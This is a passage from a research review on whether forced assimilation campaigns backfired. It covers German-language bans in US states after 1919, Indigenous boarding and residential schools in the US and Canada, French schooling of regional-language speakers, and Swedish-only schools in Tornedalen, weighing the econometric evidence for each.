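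Volunteering for the Army doesn't fit this pattern, because the sons of mixed couples turned away from it just as much as boys with two German parents did. A German father gave his sons a German surname whoever their mother was, so these boys may have had the same trouble at school in 1919 as boys with two German parents. If so, their reluctance to volunteer might have come more from resentment than from anything their parents taught them.

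The effect on names was also stronger in counties where Germans were a smaller share of the population. This fits the model's prediction that parents try harder when their children have few German friends. But the result is slightly awkward, because counties with few Germans were less likely to have had German lessons for the law to stop. Fouka notes that other theories could also explain it. For example, small communities may put more social pressure on their members.

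The effect was also stronger where more people were Lutheran. Most German-Americans were Catholic, but the Irish and the Poles dominated their church. The Lutheran churches treated German as the language of the faith and were more committed than other old Protestant churches to running their own schools. In her thesis, Fouka found a stronger reaction among men who lived near a Lutheran school. Families who wanted a German education probably chose to live near one, so this finding is better evidence of who reacted than of what effect the schools had.

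None of this shows parents making the extra effort, but the growth of Sunday schools comes closer. In slides from 2023, Fouka compares church schooling in 1916 and 1921 in places with and without a language law. She presents the change in Sunday-school enrollment as direct evidence that families replaced what the weekday schools had stopped providing. But Sunday schools depend on congregations as much as on parents, so the growth would also fit the theory that communities respond to pressure by asking more of their members.

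Worse schooling doesn't seem to explain these effects. Children who lose lessons in their first language might learn less and have fewer chances to mix with other Americans later, but the ban led the sons of two German parents to stay at school about a quarter of a year longer. Their later wages were about 12% lower, possibly because they kept to their own community, though the estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no loss.

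Fouka suggests that if a prosperous and well-integrated group reacted like this, bans may backfire even more among poor and marginalised groups, such as Muslims in Europe. But her evidence could also support the opposite prediction, because German-Americans had the churches, money and trained teachers to replace the lost lessons. A poorer minority might have been just as angry but less able to act on it.

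### Germans who hid, and immigrants who barely changed

Two other studies of the same period seem to contradict the evidence of a backlash. *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?* (Fouka, 2019) compared Germans with other nationalities before and after the United States entered the war, and found that Germans tried harder to assimilate afterwards. German immigrants gave their newborn sons names that were much less distinctively German. The names changed as much between 1917 and 1920 as in the whole previous decade, and the change also appears within families that had sons both before and after 1917. Among sixteen nationalities, Germans went from having the ninth least distinctive names to the second least distinctive.

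Germans also hurried to become citizens. In the four states with usable records, their petitions for citizenship more than doubled. They filed roughly 1,400 more between 1917 and 1925 than the earlier pattern would predict, which is close to 6% of the Germans in those states who were not yet citizens. Some changed their own names. George Washington Ochs of Philadelphia asked a court to let him become Oakes so that his sons would not have to carry a "Teutonic appellation".

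Lleras-Muney and Shertzer studied how English-only laws affected immigrant children in general and found little change in either direction. The laws modestly improved literacy among some children born abroad, mainly those who lived in cities or whose parents spoke no English. As adults, the children who had grown up under these laws earned no more than others and were no more likely to become citizens or serve in the Army. Laws that raised the age at which children could start work helped them more by keeping them in school.

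The null result and the backlash are compatible because they concern different people and different behaviour. Most immigrants of the period came from southern and eastern Europe, and few of their communities had as many of their own schools as the Germans did. If Germans were a tenth of the children in a study, a change of 7 points among them would move the average by 0.7 points. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer also didn't look at names or marriages, which showed the clearest signs of German identity. They found no direct evidence on whether states enforced the laws, so some children may have kept learning in their parents' language.

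In her 2016 paper, Fouka concludes that the ban had "no clear assimilation effect on average" among Germans but widened the gap between the sons of German couples and those of mixed couples. The lack of a clear average effect may be why her slides list her own article among the studies that found no effect.

Her two studies of Germans can also both be right, because they cover different generations. The one on wartime hostility looks at the names immigrants gave their babies, while the one on the ban looks at the names those immigrants' American-born sons later gave their own children. Both reactions could occur in one family. A father in Ohio in 1919 might name his new baby Charles to spare him trouble, but send the baby's ten-year-old brother to Sunday school to learn the German that his weekday school no longer taught. Fifteen years later, that brother might name his own son Fritz.

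The comparisons also differ. If German names became rarer everywhere but declined more slowly in Ohio than in Michigan, the ban would have caused a backlash despite the overall decline.

However, Fouka interprets names differently in the two studies. She treats a German name in the 1930s as a sign of what a man felt, and an American name in 1918 as an effort to fit in, which could include hiding. A name is both a private preference and a public signal, and people's reasons for choosing one depend on how dangerous it is to stand out. The wartime drop in German names therefore doesn't prove that the parents felt less German. Names given after the danger had passed are probably better evidence of identity, which favours the study of the ban.

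### Was it the ban or the war?

Ohio and Indiana might have banned German because people there disliked Germans more, and that dislike, rather than the ban, might have hardened the boys' identity. Fouka replies that the campaign against German was about as strong in Michigan, where only accidents of local politics kept a ban from passing. She adds that hostility peaked during the war, when men born in the 1890s were looking for wives, so it should have affected their marriages at least as much as the later marriages of boys still at school.

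Her 2019 study supplies a better argument, because it found that Germans gave their children more American names in states where the hostility was worse. If Ohio and Indiana were especially hostile, German names should have become rarer there than in Michigan and Kentucky, but the opposite happened among the sons of two German parents. This argument works only for names, and it assumes that boys react to hostility as their parents do. A frightened father may hide his German identity, while his son may remember the humiliation and refuse to fight for the country twenty years later. Wartime stigma therefore remains a serious alternative to the ban as an explanation for the volunteering result.

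Migration could also distort the results. Ferrara and Fishback (2020), in *Discrimination, Migration, and Economic Outcomes*, found that Germans were more likely to leave counties with stronger anti-German feeling, which they inferred from war casualties. If the more assimilated families left Ohio and Indiana, those who stayed would look more German even if nobody had changed. Fouka found no sign that Germans of school age left the two states in greater numbers, and her results on names and marriage mostly held when she dropped everyone who had moved out of their birth state. But she could not observe families who left before the 1920 census, and the first months after the law passed were a likely time to leave.

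### The language did not come back

The Supreme Court's ruling allowed private schools to teach in German again, but most parochial schools didn't resume. In 1910 about a fifth of public high school pupils studied German, far more than studied French. Enrollment in German collapsed during the war and never returned to its earlier level. A man who lost his German lessons at ten could still marry a German-American and give his son a German name, but he was less able to teach his son the language.

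The bans can't be the whole reason for the decline. Ohio's ban applied only through the eighth grade, not to high schools, and German also declined in states that had no ban. According to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *When Indiana Banned the German Language in 1919*, parents and school boards were already removing German classes before the United States entered the war. Evanston, Illinois, banned the language from its schools in 1918 without a state law requiring it. Many boys in Michigan and Kentucky must also have lost their German lessons, so Fouka's estimates partly measure the additional effect of a state ban.

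## What did the residential and boarding schools for Indigenous children do?

German-American parents could replace lost lessons at home or in Sunday school. Indigenous parents in the United States and Canada had far less chance to do so, because the governments took their children away. In the model of cultural transmission, removal pushes the parents' effort $d$ towards zero however much they care, and a child keeps the culture only if somebody else passes it on. Removal should therefore assimilate children more reliably than a language ban does. The evidence mostly supports this prediction for the pupils themselves, but is much less clear for their descendants.

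### How the schools worked

In 1879 the United States had 107 day schools and 52 boarding schools on or near the reservations where most Native Americans lived. Officials complained that pupils went back to tribal ways every evening or vacation. That year an Army captain, Richard Henry Pratt, opened the Carlisle Indian School in Pennsylvania, far from most of its pupils' homes. He later described his aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man." By the early 1900s there were 25 of these off-reservation schools.

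*Coercive Assimilation Policy and Ethnic Identification Across Generations* (Maruthiah 2024) describes how the schools operated. Children usually stayed for three to five years without going home. Staff banned tribal languages and religions, and mixed children from different tribes so that they would have to speak English to each other. Some pupils also spent up to a year living with white families. Officials took some children by force. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs began to require parental consent in 1893, but forced removals probably continued, since the government had to reissue its rules against them in 1917.

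The off-reservation schools were only part of the system. The Department of the Interior's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (2022) counted 408 boarding schools that the federal government ran or supported between 1819 and 1969. *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Report Volume 2* (Newland, 2024) calls the system a policy of forced assimilation that lasted a century and a half. According to NICWA, a Native American child-welfare organisation, the second volume raised the count to 417, identified 1,025 other institutions with similar aims, and confirmed that at least 973 children had died.

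Canada modelled its residential schools, which the government funded and churches ran, on the American ones. About 150,000 children attended 139 officially recognised schools, the last of which closed in 1996. From 1920, the law could compel registered Indian children aged seven to fifteen to attend, and parents who refused risked fines or prison. Between 1930 and 1945, about half of the registered children in school attended a residential school.

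Staff punished children for speaking their own languages, in some cases by beating them badly enough to leave scars or pushing needles into their tongues. Disease and hunger were common. *Indian Residential Schools, Height, and Body Mass Post-1930* (Auld and Feir, 2019) cites an investigation of 35 prairie schools in 1907 and 1909. At the worst of them, three quarters of the children who had attended in its 16 years were already dead. At another school, before reforms in 1957, children received about 1,500 calories a day, mostly from bread and potatoes. Physical and sexual abuse was so widespread that officials later expected to approve about 29,000 claims for it. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, which resulted from a legal settlement with former pupils, concluded in 2015 that the system amounted to cultural genocide.

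Families resisted at the time. Canadian parents hid their children, bargained with the government's local agent or fought the officials who came to collect them. After 1945, parents who refused to send their children could lose a monthly allowance. In the United States, some tribes used economic sanctions or beatings to make returning pupils take part in rituals again. This fits the theory that communities under pressure demand more of their members, although these children had not chosen to leave.

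### Did the pupils assimilate?

A simple comparison of former pupils with other registered Indians suggests that the Canadian schools failed to assimilate children, but the two groups differed in ways that could explain the results. *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (Feir, 2013) used a 1991 survey of registered Indians aged 20 to 65 in the four western provinces. About 15% of former pupils had recently taken part in traditional activities, compared with 7% of those who had not attended, and former pupils were less likely to have a job. Officials had tended to pick children from poorer and more traditional families. Former pupils were also nearly ten years older on average, so they belonged to a generation with more traditional habits.

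Feir addressed this problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes who attends a school but should not otherwise affect their lives. After 1945 the Canadian government wanted to close the schools, and the Catholic Church resisted. The Church had less reason to resist where it already had many churches and other institutions, so attendance fell faster in heavily Catholic districts. Feir multiplied the Catholic share of each community's non-Indigenous neighbours in 1941 by the national decline in enrolment, and used the result to predict who attended. The method controls for permanent differences between communities and for changes that affected everyone of the same age. It would give a wrong answer if, for example, discrimination against Indigenous people declined faster in Catholic districts for other reasons.

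This correction reverses the results. Attendance made people about 15 percentage points more likely to have a job and about 15 points less likely to receive government transfers. It also made them about 16 points more likely to live outside an Indigenous community. About 20% of former pupils spoke an Indigenous language at home. Feir estimates that if they had not attended, at least 27.6% would have done so, and nearly twice as many would have taken part in traditional activities as actually did.

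A second method, based on when the nearest school opened and closed, gave similar results. Feir also found almost no connection between those dates and how non-Indigenous people in the same districts fared, which makes it less likely that a local economic boom explains the results.

Gregg (2018), in *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools*, found a similar pattern in the United States by comparing present-day reservations. Reservations that sent a larger share of their pupils to off-reservation schools between 1911 and 1932 now have more people who speak only English, higher incomes, less poverty and more high school graduates. The pattern held when Gregg predicted attendance from the distance to the nearest off-reservation school that later closed. But the study compares places rather than people, so it can't show what happened to pupils who never moved back. Reservations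 near a school may also have been closer to towns and jobs.

These economic gains do not justify the schools. Feir compares the schools with what the same government offered other Indigenous children, often an underfunded day school and no high school within reach. That comparison can't show that children had to be taken from their parents to learn to read. It also leaves out the children who died, since only survivors could answer a survey in 1991. The survey excluded prisoners and homeless people, and its oldest respondents were born around 1926, after the years with the worst recorded death rates.

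Auld and Feir found that attending the schools made Canadian pupils between half an inch and an inch taller as adults, but only those born after about 1960 benefited substantially. By then the government had improved the schools' food and medical care and was sending them sick children who could not see a doctor at home, so the gain partly reflects how little care the government provided elsewhere. In the United States, research on more than 700 former pupils from the Northern Plains, described on Giving Compass, linked experiences such as starting school by age seven and rarely seeing family to worse health as adults.

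### The other children in the dormitory

Feir's most useful comparison for explaining assimilation is between two groups of Indigenous children who lived away from home. One group went to residential schools, and the other went to ordinary schools while staying with non-Indigenous families or in boarding homes. As adults, the residential pupils were more likely to live on a reserve and to speak an Indigenous language at home, even though their schools had tried much harder to suppress Indigenous culture.

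In the transmission model, both groups had lost most of $d$, but the residential pupils kept a higher $m$ because they lived among other Indigenous children. Feir concludes that assimilation depended more on removing children from people who knew the culture than on force. This comparison uses a smaller sample, and the families who took in the second group may have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that the bans and punishments were not what made the schools effective. French schools spread a national language without removing children from their homes.

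Extreme abuse didn't make the schools more effective either. Feir calculated the share of each school's pupils in each decade who later won a claim for abuse, which reached 44% in the worst case. In the worst 1% of cases, the economic gains disappeared and former pupils were much less likely to be employed. The 2013 draft concludes that highly abusive schools affected only cultural connection. The published article, *The long-term effects of forcible assimilation policy* (Feir, 2016), concludes more cautiously that the finding of both cultural and economic assimilation may not hold for these schools. Only about 70 people in the sample had attended them, so the evidence is limited. Neither version shows that abuse strengthened anyone's attachment to their culture.

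### Did the effect reverse in their children?

Maruthiah provides the best statistical evidence for a delayed backlash. He worked out when an off-reservation school first recruited on each reservation, then compared men who had been young enough to go with men who were already over 20 by then, across reservations that recruiters reached in different years. His sample was 10,622 men on 69 reservations in the 1910 census, and he traced some of their sons to the 1940 census.

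| Outcome | Men exposed to the schools | Their sons in 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke English | Up 12 points | Not measured |
| Gave their eldest son a Western name | Up 12 points | Not measured |
| Had a white wife | Up 2 points | Down 27 points |
| Counted as white by census-takers | Up 9 points (in 1920) | Down 30 points |
| Working or looking for work | No change | Down 8 points |

The fathers who attended the schools became more assimilated but no richer. Many had learned trades that were not in demand on the reservation. Their sons married and lived more like other Native Americans than did the sons of men who had been too old for the schools. Maruthiah interprets this as cultural resistance, passed down from fathers who had learned to fit in without giving up their identity.

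One such father was Chauncey Yellow Robe, a Lakota who spoke no English when he arrived at Carlisle in 1883. He became a model student and married a white American, so he would have looked like one of Pratt's successes in a census. But he also taught his daughters about the Lakota language and customs, and one of them became a well-known Native American folklorist.

The size of the reversal is doubtful. The estimated fall of 27 percentage points in marriages to white women is based on about 1,500 sons on 20 reservations, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 45 points. Exposure raised recorded attendance by only about 3 points. The true increase was larger, because the records cover only some schools and miss many pupils. But if the sons' marriages did change by 27 points, the schools must also have affected many families whose fathers never attended.

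Tracing people between censuses also introduces errors. Only 1.5% of the fathers had white wives in 1910, but about a third of the traced sons did in 1940. Some of that jump may come from wrongly matching a Native American boy to a white man of the same name. Such errors wouldn't by themselves explain why the sons of exposed fathers were less likely to appear as white, but they make the figures less reliable.

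Maruthiah also found that the reversal was concentrated on reservations with a single tribe or band. Marriages to white women fell by 28 points there, compared with an insignificant 4 points on mixed reservations. This supports his explanation, because people could organise more easily on single-group reservations. But the estimate for all reservations, which should normally lie between those two figures, is also about 28 points. The calculations used slightly different samples and controls, so the result seems sensitive to such choices.

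He finds no sign in newspapers that white hostility had grown, which counts against discrimination as the cause. It is harder to rule out that former pupils went home because they found no work elsewhere, and that their sons therefore grew up on the reservation and married women they met there. In that case, census records would look the same whether or not anyone felt more Lakota or Navajo.

Canadian evidence on the next generation is different. *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education* (Feir, 2015) studied children aged seven to fifteen in 2001, some of whose mothers had attended residential schools. Feir accounted for the grandparents' ancestry and whether the mother's siblings had attended, to allow for how officials chose pupils. Children whose mothers had attended were taller and more active than the others, but about 12 percentage points less likely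 to enjoy school almost all the time and 15 points less likely to get on very well with their teachers. They were also 4 points more likely to have been suspended or expelled.

These children did not participate more in traditional culture, so there is no sign of the stronger identity that Maruthiah infers. They seem instead to have inherited a distrust of schools. This is a backlash in a narrow sense, since the schools were meant to make Indigenous families accept Western education. Jones's *An Economic Analysis of the Treaty Right to Education* describes the same puzzle, in which the schools raised the education of those who attended, but later generations of their families have tended to get less education.

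Feir suggests that mothers support a school less when it ignores their culture. Having a mother who went to residential school made children about 17 percentage points less likely to like school if they had not learned an Indigenous language from their teachers, but made no clear difference if they had. The other measures, such as getting on with teachers, don't clearly show this contrast, so the evidence for this explanation comes largely from one survey question.

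### From the schools to a political movement

Mixing tribes may have been the American schools' biggest miscalculation. Officials did it to spread English, but it also gave children from distant peoples a shared language and shared grievances. Historians have argued that this helped create an "Indian" identity that reached beyond the tribe. The Society of American Indians, founded in 1911, was the first national civil rights organisation run by Native Americans. At least 10 of the 18 members of its first executive committee had attended an off-reservation school. The society called for citizenship, better schools and access to the courts. It broke up in the early 1920s, but the government met many of its demands in the following years.

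Maruthiah confirms that former pupils were more likely to join. Their membership rate was about 1.2 percentage points higher, in a sample where only one man in a thousand belonged. This correlation is based on a dozen or so members. Lobbying Washington also required reading and writing English, so the schools may have taught pupils the skills for activism without strengthening the identity that motivated it.

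He also found former pupils and their children more often on lists of reservation members from around 1930, which suggests that they had kept in touch with home. But he could identify former pupils only by matching names in school registers to names in the census. People whose names clerks spelled consistently are easier to find in any list, so consistent spelling may explain part of this result.

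The evidence for later decades is historical, not statistical. Maruthiah suggests that the Society of American Indians may have prepared the way for later civil rights organisations, such as the National Congress of American Indians. An essay in Deseret News (2025) recalls Evangeline Parsons Yazzie, who went months and years at boarding school without anyone telling her "I love you", and who became an author and a specialist in the Navajo language. These examples show that some students kept their Indigenous identity, but not how many would have become activists or language teachers without the schools.

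In Canada, the schools led to the largest class-action settlement in the country's history, won by former pupils. The settlement shows that people suffered harm and organised to seek redress, but not that they identified more strongly as Cree or Ojibwe than their grandparents did. Someone who had completely lost their people's language could join the claim, and had a particularly good reason to.

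Language revival is likewise a response to the campaign's success as well as a sign of its failure, because people revive a language when they are losing it. Before the late 1960s, Indigenous parents in Canada had no say in how schools taught their children. By the 2000s, about 60% of children living on reserves went to schools run by their own First Nation, and some pupils learned an Indigenous language from their teachers. Carvalho and colleagues would call this "turning out", where a community takes over the curriculum instead of avoiding school.

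A campaign can therefore achieve its aim with the people it targets, do them terrible harm, and decades later give their descendants a political cause. A researcher in 1910 would have found assimilation on most measures, while one who looked only at politics in the 2010s might have concluded that the policy had backfired completely.

Indigenous movements also fought over land, treaties and the right to govern themselves, and might have grown without the schools. New Zealand did not remove Māori children on a comparable scale, although its schools long discouraged them from speaking their language, and Māori campaigners still built a strong language revival from the 1970s. This makes it doubtful that the boarding schools caused the revivals in North America, though they probably influenced what people there demanded. In the United States, a bill to create a truth and healing commission on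 the schools was still pending in December 2025. Doyle (2025), in *Unbound*, argues that neither country's efforts will heal the damage until they return the land that the schools helped to take.

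## How did French schools make the regions speak French?

France spread its national language without taking children from their parents, and scholars often treat it as the model of a successful campaign. *French* (Blanc and Kubo, 2023) cites a 1794 estimate by the revolutionary priest Henri Grégoire that only three million of the country's 29 million people could speak French. Most southerners spoke varieties of Occitan, whose closest relative is Catalan. Northerners spoke dialects related to French, and people in smaller regions spoke Breton, Basque, Flemish or Alsatian. Almost everyone in France now speaks French, and most of the other languages are endangered. This spread of French at the expense of other languages is called francization.

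Grégoire's figure of about a tenth covers people who spoke French well. He also counted at least six million people who knew no French, and about as many who could not keep up a conversation in it. That leaves roughly half the population, who could converse in French but did not speak it well. Grégoire had a reason to make the problem look large, because he was campaigning against regional speech. His report's title called for France to "annihilate" the *patois*, a dismissive word for such speech.

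### From translators to teachers

The revolutionaries at first accommodated the regions' languages. Lespoux recounts in *Foreigners from within?* that a 1790 decree authorised the translation of laws into local languages, and that Dugas ran a translation agency for about thirty southern departments. By 1794 the government found translation costly and ineffective, and had begun to associate the languages with its enemies. "Federalism and superstition speak Low-Breton," the politician Bertrand Barère told his colleagues. That July a decree made French compulsory in public and private documents, with six months in prison for violations. Robespierre fell a few days later and the government suspended the decree. In any case, the state had few teachers able to teach French.

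In June 1833 François Guizot, the minister of public instruction, brought in a law that provided for a network of boys' primary schools and a teacher-training college in every department. A corps of state inspectors soon followed. Guizot told teachers in a letter that universal primary schooling was now one of the guarantees of order and social stability. His adviser Paul Lorain described each school as a colony of the French language in a conquered country. Within three years the ministry had sent out a million copies of a French reading primer. The number of primary school pupils rose from 1.3 million in 1829 to more than 4.6 million in 1872.

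The Third Republic, founded in 1870, went further. The laws of 1881 and 1882, named after the minister Jules Ferry, made primary schooling free, secular, and compulsory from age six to thirteen. Under the version published by the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale, if a child missed school four times in a month without a good excuse, the father or guardian had to come to the town hall, where a local school commission would remind him of the rules. Families could still teach their children at home, according to the text reproduced by the teachers' union SNES.

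Neither Guizot's law nor Ferry's explicitly banned regional languages. Teachers mostly kept them out anyway, and in 1863 only 92 of 65,338 public primary schools taught in a regional language. Many teachers also used an object called the "signal" or "symbol". The first child caught speaking patois had to hold it until he caught another child doing the same, and whoever held it at the end of the day was punished. Lespoux says the practice was widespread but not systematic, and that it survived in some places until the Second World War. Occitan speakers now call the treatment of their language *vergonha*, which means shame.

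Teachers disagreed about how to teach French to children who spoke none. Some wanted to start from the language the children already knew. Others followed Irénée Carré, whose "maternal method" used only French from the first day and treated six-year-olds as if they had no language yet. Lespoux argues that pupils passed the schools' contempt for regional speech on to their families, who gave up their language partly because of that contempt and partly because they understood that French led to better jobs.

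In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the best-known account of this change, the historian Eugen Weber argued that much of the countryside was still not French in language or loyalty in 1870, and that schools, railways, roads and military service had largely made it so by 1914. Weber describes how teachers suppressed Breton in schools, but much of the resistance he records was indifference. Peasants kept their children at home because they saw no use for what the schools taught. They changed their minds when better transport brought markets and jobs within reach, and children who could read and speak French could earn more. Guizot had met the same indifference in 1834, when he complained that 21,000 communes (municipalities) either felt no need for primary schooling or did not dare to do what it required.

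### Villages on either side of 500 inhabitants

Weber relied on reports, letters and local records. Blanc and Kubo wanted to measure how much the schools themselves contributed to the spread of French. They used regression discontinuity to compare villages that were alike except that the state had intervened in the schooling of some of them. On their reading, Guizot's law applied to communes with more than 500 inhabitants, so a village of 520 had to provide a state-supervised school and a village of 480 did not.

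The evidence on language comes from the *Atlas Linguistique de la France*. Between 1897 and 1901 its fieldworker, Edmond Edmont, travelled to 577 French communes about 25 kilometres apart and asked how people said 1,920 words and expressions. He usually questioned only one or two people in each commune. The timing was useful because most adults in 1900 had finished school before the Ferry laws.

Blanc and Kubo took fifty common words, such as "dog", "rain" and "star", and compared each village's version with the one used in Le Plessis-Robinson, ten kilometres from Paris. The distance between two words is

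$$D = \frac{\text{fewest letters to insert, delete or replace}}{\text{number of letters in the longer word}}$$

Some southern villages said *cel* for *ciel*, the French for "sky". Adding one letter turns *cel* into *ciel*, so the distance is 1/4. For *ceu* it is 2/4, since it takes adding one letter and replacing another. The real calculation uses phonetic symbols instead of ordinary spelling. A village's score is the average over all fifty words.

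Speech in villages just above 500 inhabitants was closer to French by 0.09 to 0.11, about 20% of the distance it would otherwise have had. Roughly three quarters of the gap came from differences in language and the rest from accent. In the south, people seem to have replaced their own words with French ones, while in the north the dialects also moved closer to Parisian pronunciation.

Blanc and Kubo describe 20% as the least by which the distance from French could have fallen between 1833 and 1900 in villages just above the line. Let $y_0$ be the distance in 1833, which they assume was the same on both sides. In 1900 it is $y_N$ below the line and $y_S$ above it. The total fall above the line is

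$$1-\frac{y_S}{y_0} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{y_S}{y_N} \approx 20\% \qquad \text{if } y_0 \ge y_N$$

For example, suppose the distances from French in 1900 were 0.4 for villages above the line and 0.5 for those below it, close to the actual estimates. The first distance is 20% smaller than the second. If both groups started at 0.6, the villages above the line moved a third of the way to French, and those below it moved a sixth.

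By the same numbers, two generations after Guizot's law an average village just above the line was still about four fifths as far from French as a village without the state's intervention. The early schools therefore sped up francization but were far from completing it, and the later causes that Weber emphasises could explain much of the rest.

### What one survey can show

The atlas recorded each village only once, so it can't show how a village's speech changed. The estimate of the schools' effect therefore assumes that in 1833 the speech of villages with 480 people was as different from that of Paris as the speech of villages with 520. The two groups were alike in altitude, climate and distance from railways, which makes the assumption more plausible. Villages near Paris also tended to be smaller, which should have made villages below the population cutoff speak more like Paris and so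 hidden part of the schools' effect.

The sample is small, with only 60 to 141 villages close enough to the line to count, depending on the method. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%.

The cut-off of 500 inhabitants is also less clear than it looks. In the Bulletin des lois, the official record of French legislation, Article 9 of Guizot's law obliges every commune to maintain a primary school, alone or with its neighbours, and gives no minimum population. Montalbo (2021), in *State intervention, education supply and economic growth in nineteenth-century France*, uses the same cut-off as Blanc and Kubo and finds that schooling increased communes' later growth. Communes above the cut-off did raise more tax to pay for schools after the law. But no surviving data show which communes built a school, and about two thirds of villages of this size already offered some teaching.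 Blanc and Kubo think that trained teachers and a standard curriculum probably mattered more than new buildings.

Other laws also used a threshold of 500 people. An 1831 law barred close relatives from serving together on the councils of communes with more than 500 people. The *Loi sur l'enseignement primaire* of 1867 required communes of 500 or more to have a girls' school, unless the department granted an exemption. Blanc and Kubo found the gap when they sorted villages by their 1836 population, but not when they used later censuses, which suggests that Guizot's law was the main cause. But most villages above the threshold in 1836 were probably still above it thirty years later, so girls' schools may have added to the effect, particularly if mothers did most of the talking to small children.

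The atlas also omits much of the territory where it was hardest to spread French, because its makers set out to study Romance languages, and Breton, Basque and Alsatian are not Romance. Blanc and Kubo further exclude Corsica and the areas that changed hands in the nineteenth century, including Alsace-Lorraine. Their result mainly concerns Occitan and the northern dialects, so it can't rule out a backlash in Brittany or the Basque Country.

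### Did speaking French make people feel French?

The villagers' use of French in daily life, and not only at school, does not show that they had adopted a national identity, though Blanc and Kubo argue that it does. German-Americans lost their language while the sons of German couples, at least, chose more German names for their own children. A villager might also have switched to French to sell cattle. Later behaviour is better evidence of how people felt.

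Blanc and Kubo could study resistance and collaboration in nearly all French communes, instead of only those in the atlas. Villages just above the line were more likely to be the birthplace of someone who won the Resistance Medal for opposing the German occupation in the Second World War, and less likely to be the birthplace of someone who joined the Gestapo, German intelligence or the Waffen-SS. The medal result is clear only for whether a village had any winner, not for how many it had. Such collaborators came from only about 2% of villages near the line.

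In 1969 President Charles de Gaulle held a referendum on giving more power to the regions. Support was 2 to 6 percentage points lower in villages just above the line. Blanc and Kubo had village results only for Lorraine and Provence, and the effect is barely significant in either region alone. De Gaulle had also tied the vote to a reform of the Senate and promised to resign if he lost, so many no votes were probably against him. Marine Le Pen, the nationalist right's presidential candidate in 2017, did slightly worse in villages above the line, so national identity did not mean support for the nationalist right.

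These findings would be evidence of real assimilation if they held up, but they deserve much less confidence than the effect on language. The law of 1831 is a bigger problem here, because a rule that stopped one family from controlling the council could hardly teach anyone French but might have changed local politics for generations. The abstract of the study's newest version, *The Making of France* (Blanc and Kubo, 2026), still describes the construction of a national identity but no longer mentions the Resistance, collaboration or the referendum.

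### Local elites and willing parents

The new version also keeps two explanations for the schools' success, the presence of "knowledge elites" and demand for education. To locate the elites, the 2023 version used 1770s subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a major reference work of the French Enlightenment. Schools had a larger effect on language where more subscribers lived within 50 kilometres. The effect was about the same in rich and poor departments, so the subscriptions aren't just a sign of wealth. Local notables had direct power over the schools through municipal councils, which supervised the teachers, and district committees, which chose textbooks from the approved list.

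The effect was also larger where the number of pupils grew fastest after the law. This is weak evidence about demand, because more pupils will learn more French whatever made them enrol. Steam power is a better measure. The schools had more effect in departments that had more of it, where an education was presumably worth more, and being near a coalfield made no difference to the effect. Blanc and Kubo warn that these comparisons split an already small sample, but the results fit Weber's account, in which peasants accepted school once they stood to gain from it.

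The schools also had a larger effect where most priests had sworn loyalty to the secular state, as the Revolution required. In Morbihan, in Brittany, most had refused. The clergy there did not want children to learn French because they thought it would expose them to dangerous books and irreligious company. Keeping Breton was a way to keep children Catholic, which gave parents and priests a reason to resist French that had little to do with the language itself.

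### Swedish schools for Finnish speakers

A similar campaign had a different result in Tornedalen, a Swedish region on the Finnish border where most people spoke Finnish. From 1889 the state offered to fund primary schools in the region's poor parishes if they taught only in Swedish. Parishes could decline, though many could hardly afford a school otherwise. By 1912 Finnish had disappeared from the curriculum, and the ban on it lasted until 1957.

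Sandström (2026), in *Education, Language, and Identity*, followed children from the 1890 census until they had children of their own. Using difference-in-differences, she compared those aged 4 to 12 when a school opened with those aged 13 to 21, and tested whether the difference between the two age groups was larger in villages within 5 kilometres of a new school than in similar villages more than 10 kilometres away. She scored names from 0 to 100 by how Swedish they were, much as Fouka did for German names.

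The children exposed to the schools later gave their own children names that were about 6% less Swedish, a small backlash of 1.3 points on the scale. It came mainly from men, who were also the ones the reform had brought into school. Exposed men were 8 percentage points more likely to report any education, while women's schooling hardly changed. The backlash was strongest in places that had no teacher before, where families that preferred a Finnish-speaking school had no alternative.

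The pupils' neighbours, by contrast, were assimilating. Around the time a school opened, parents in the village began to give their babies more Swedish names, and Sandström found the same change between siblings born before and after the opening. She concludes that the pupils turned away because of their own experience of school, not because their communities had organised them to resist.

This does not fit well with theories in which backlash comes from parents who try harder or communities that become stricter. Reactance or humiliation in the classroom would explain it better. But as with the German-Americans, baby names are limited evidence of what parents were teaching their older children at home. The two findings also come from different times, since most of the pupils named their children years after the schools opened.

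If French pupils reacted as the pupils in Sweden did, Blanc and Kubo's atlas would not show it, because it records words for things like "sky" and "dog" but not whom people married or what they named their children. Judged by language alone, the campaign in Tornedalen might well have looked like a success, since Swedish is now the main language there and some residents speak Finnish only as a second language.

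### Regional movements and lost languages

Some resistance in France came after the schools had largely succeeded in making the regions speak French. In the 1930s Nazi Germany and fascist Italy encouraged separatist groups in Brittany, Corsica and Alsace, which made the government more suspicious of regional languages. In the 1960s and 1970s regional activists began to accuse Paris of "internal colonialism", meaning that it exploited the provinces and imposed its culture on them as it had overseas. In Corsica an armed group began a bombing campaign in 1976, and nationalists came to lead the island's regional government in 2015.

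The schools gave these movements a grievance. Lespoux writes that the language policy made people attached to their regional language see themselves as second-class citizens. But most of the activists had grown up with French and could not return their regions to the old languages. Their movements also stayed fairly small, except in Corsica. Elsewhere, then, they look more like a late protest against a policy that had succeeded than a sign that it had backfired.

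The government banned regional languages from schools in 1925, but later made some concessions. The Deixonne law of 1951 let volunteer teachers offer an hour a week of Breton, Basque, Catalan or Occitan outside normal school hours. The government did not extend this to Corsican until 1974 or to Alsatian until 1988, because officials thought those languages were more likely to encourage separatism. Since 2008 the constitution has described regional languages as part of France's heritage, but the Constitutional Council ruled that this gives nobody a right to use them.

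A shared language has benefits. Blanc and Kubo found more migration between departments that spoke more similarly, even after allowing for the distance between them, though this is only a correlation. Lespoux objects to the state imposing French in place of the regional languages, not to teaching everyone French. He argues that it could have taught both, as some teachers proposed at the time. Bilingual and immersion schools now teach some children both, but too few to replace the speakers who are dying.

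## Which other assimilation campaigns backfired?

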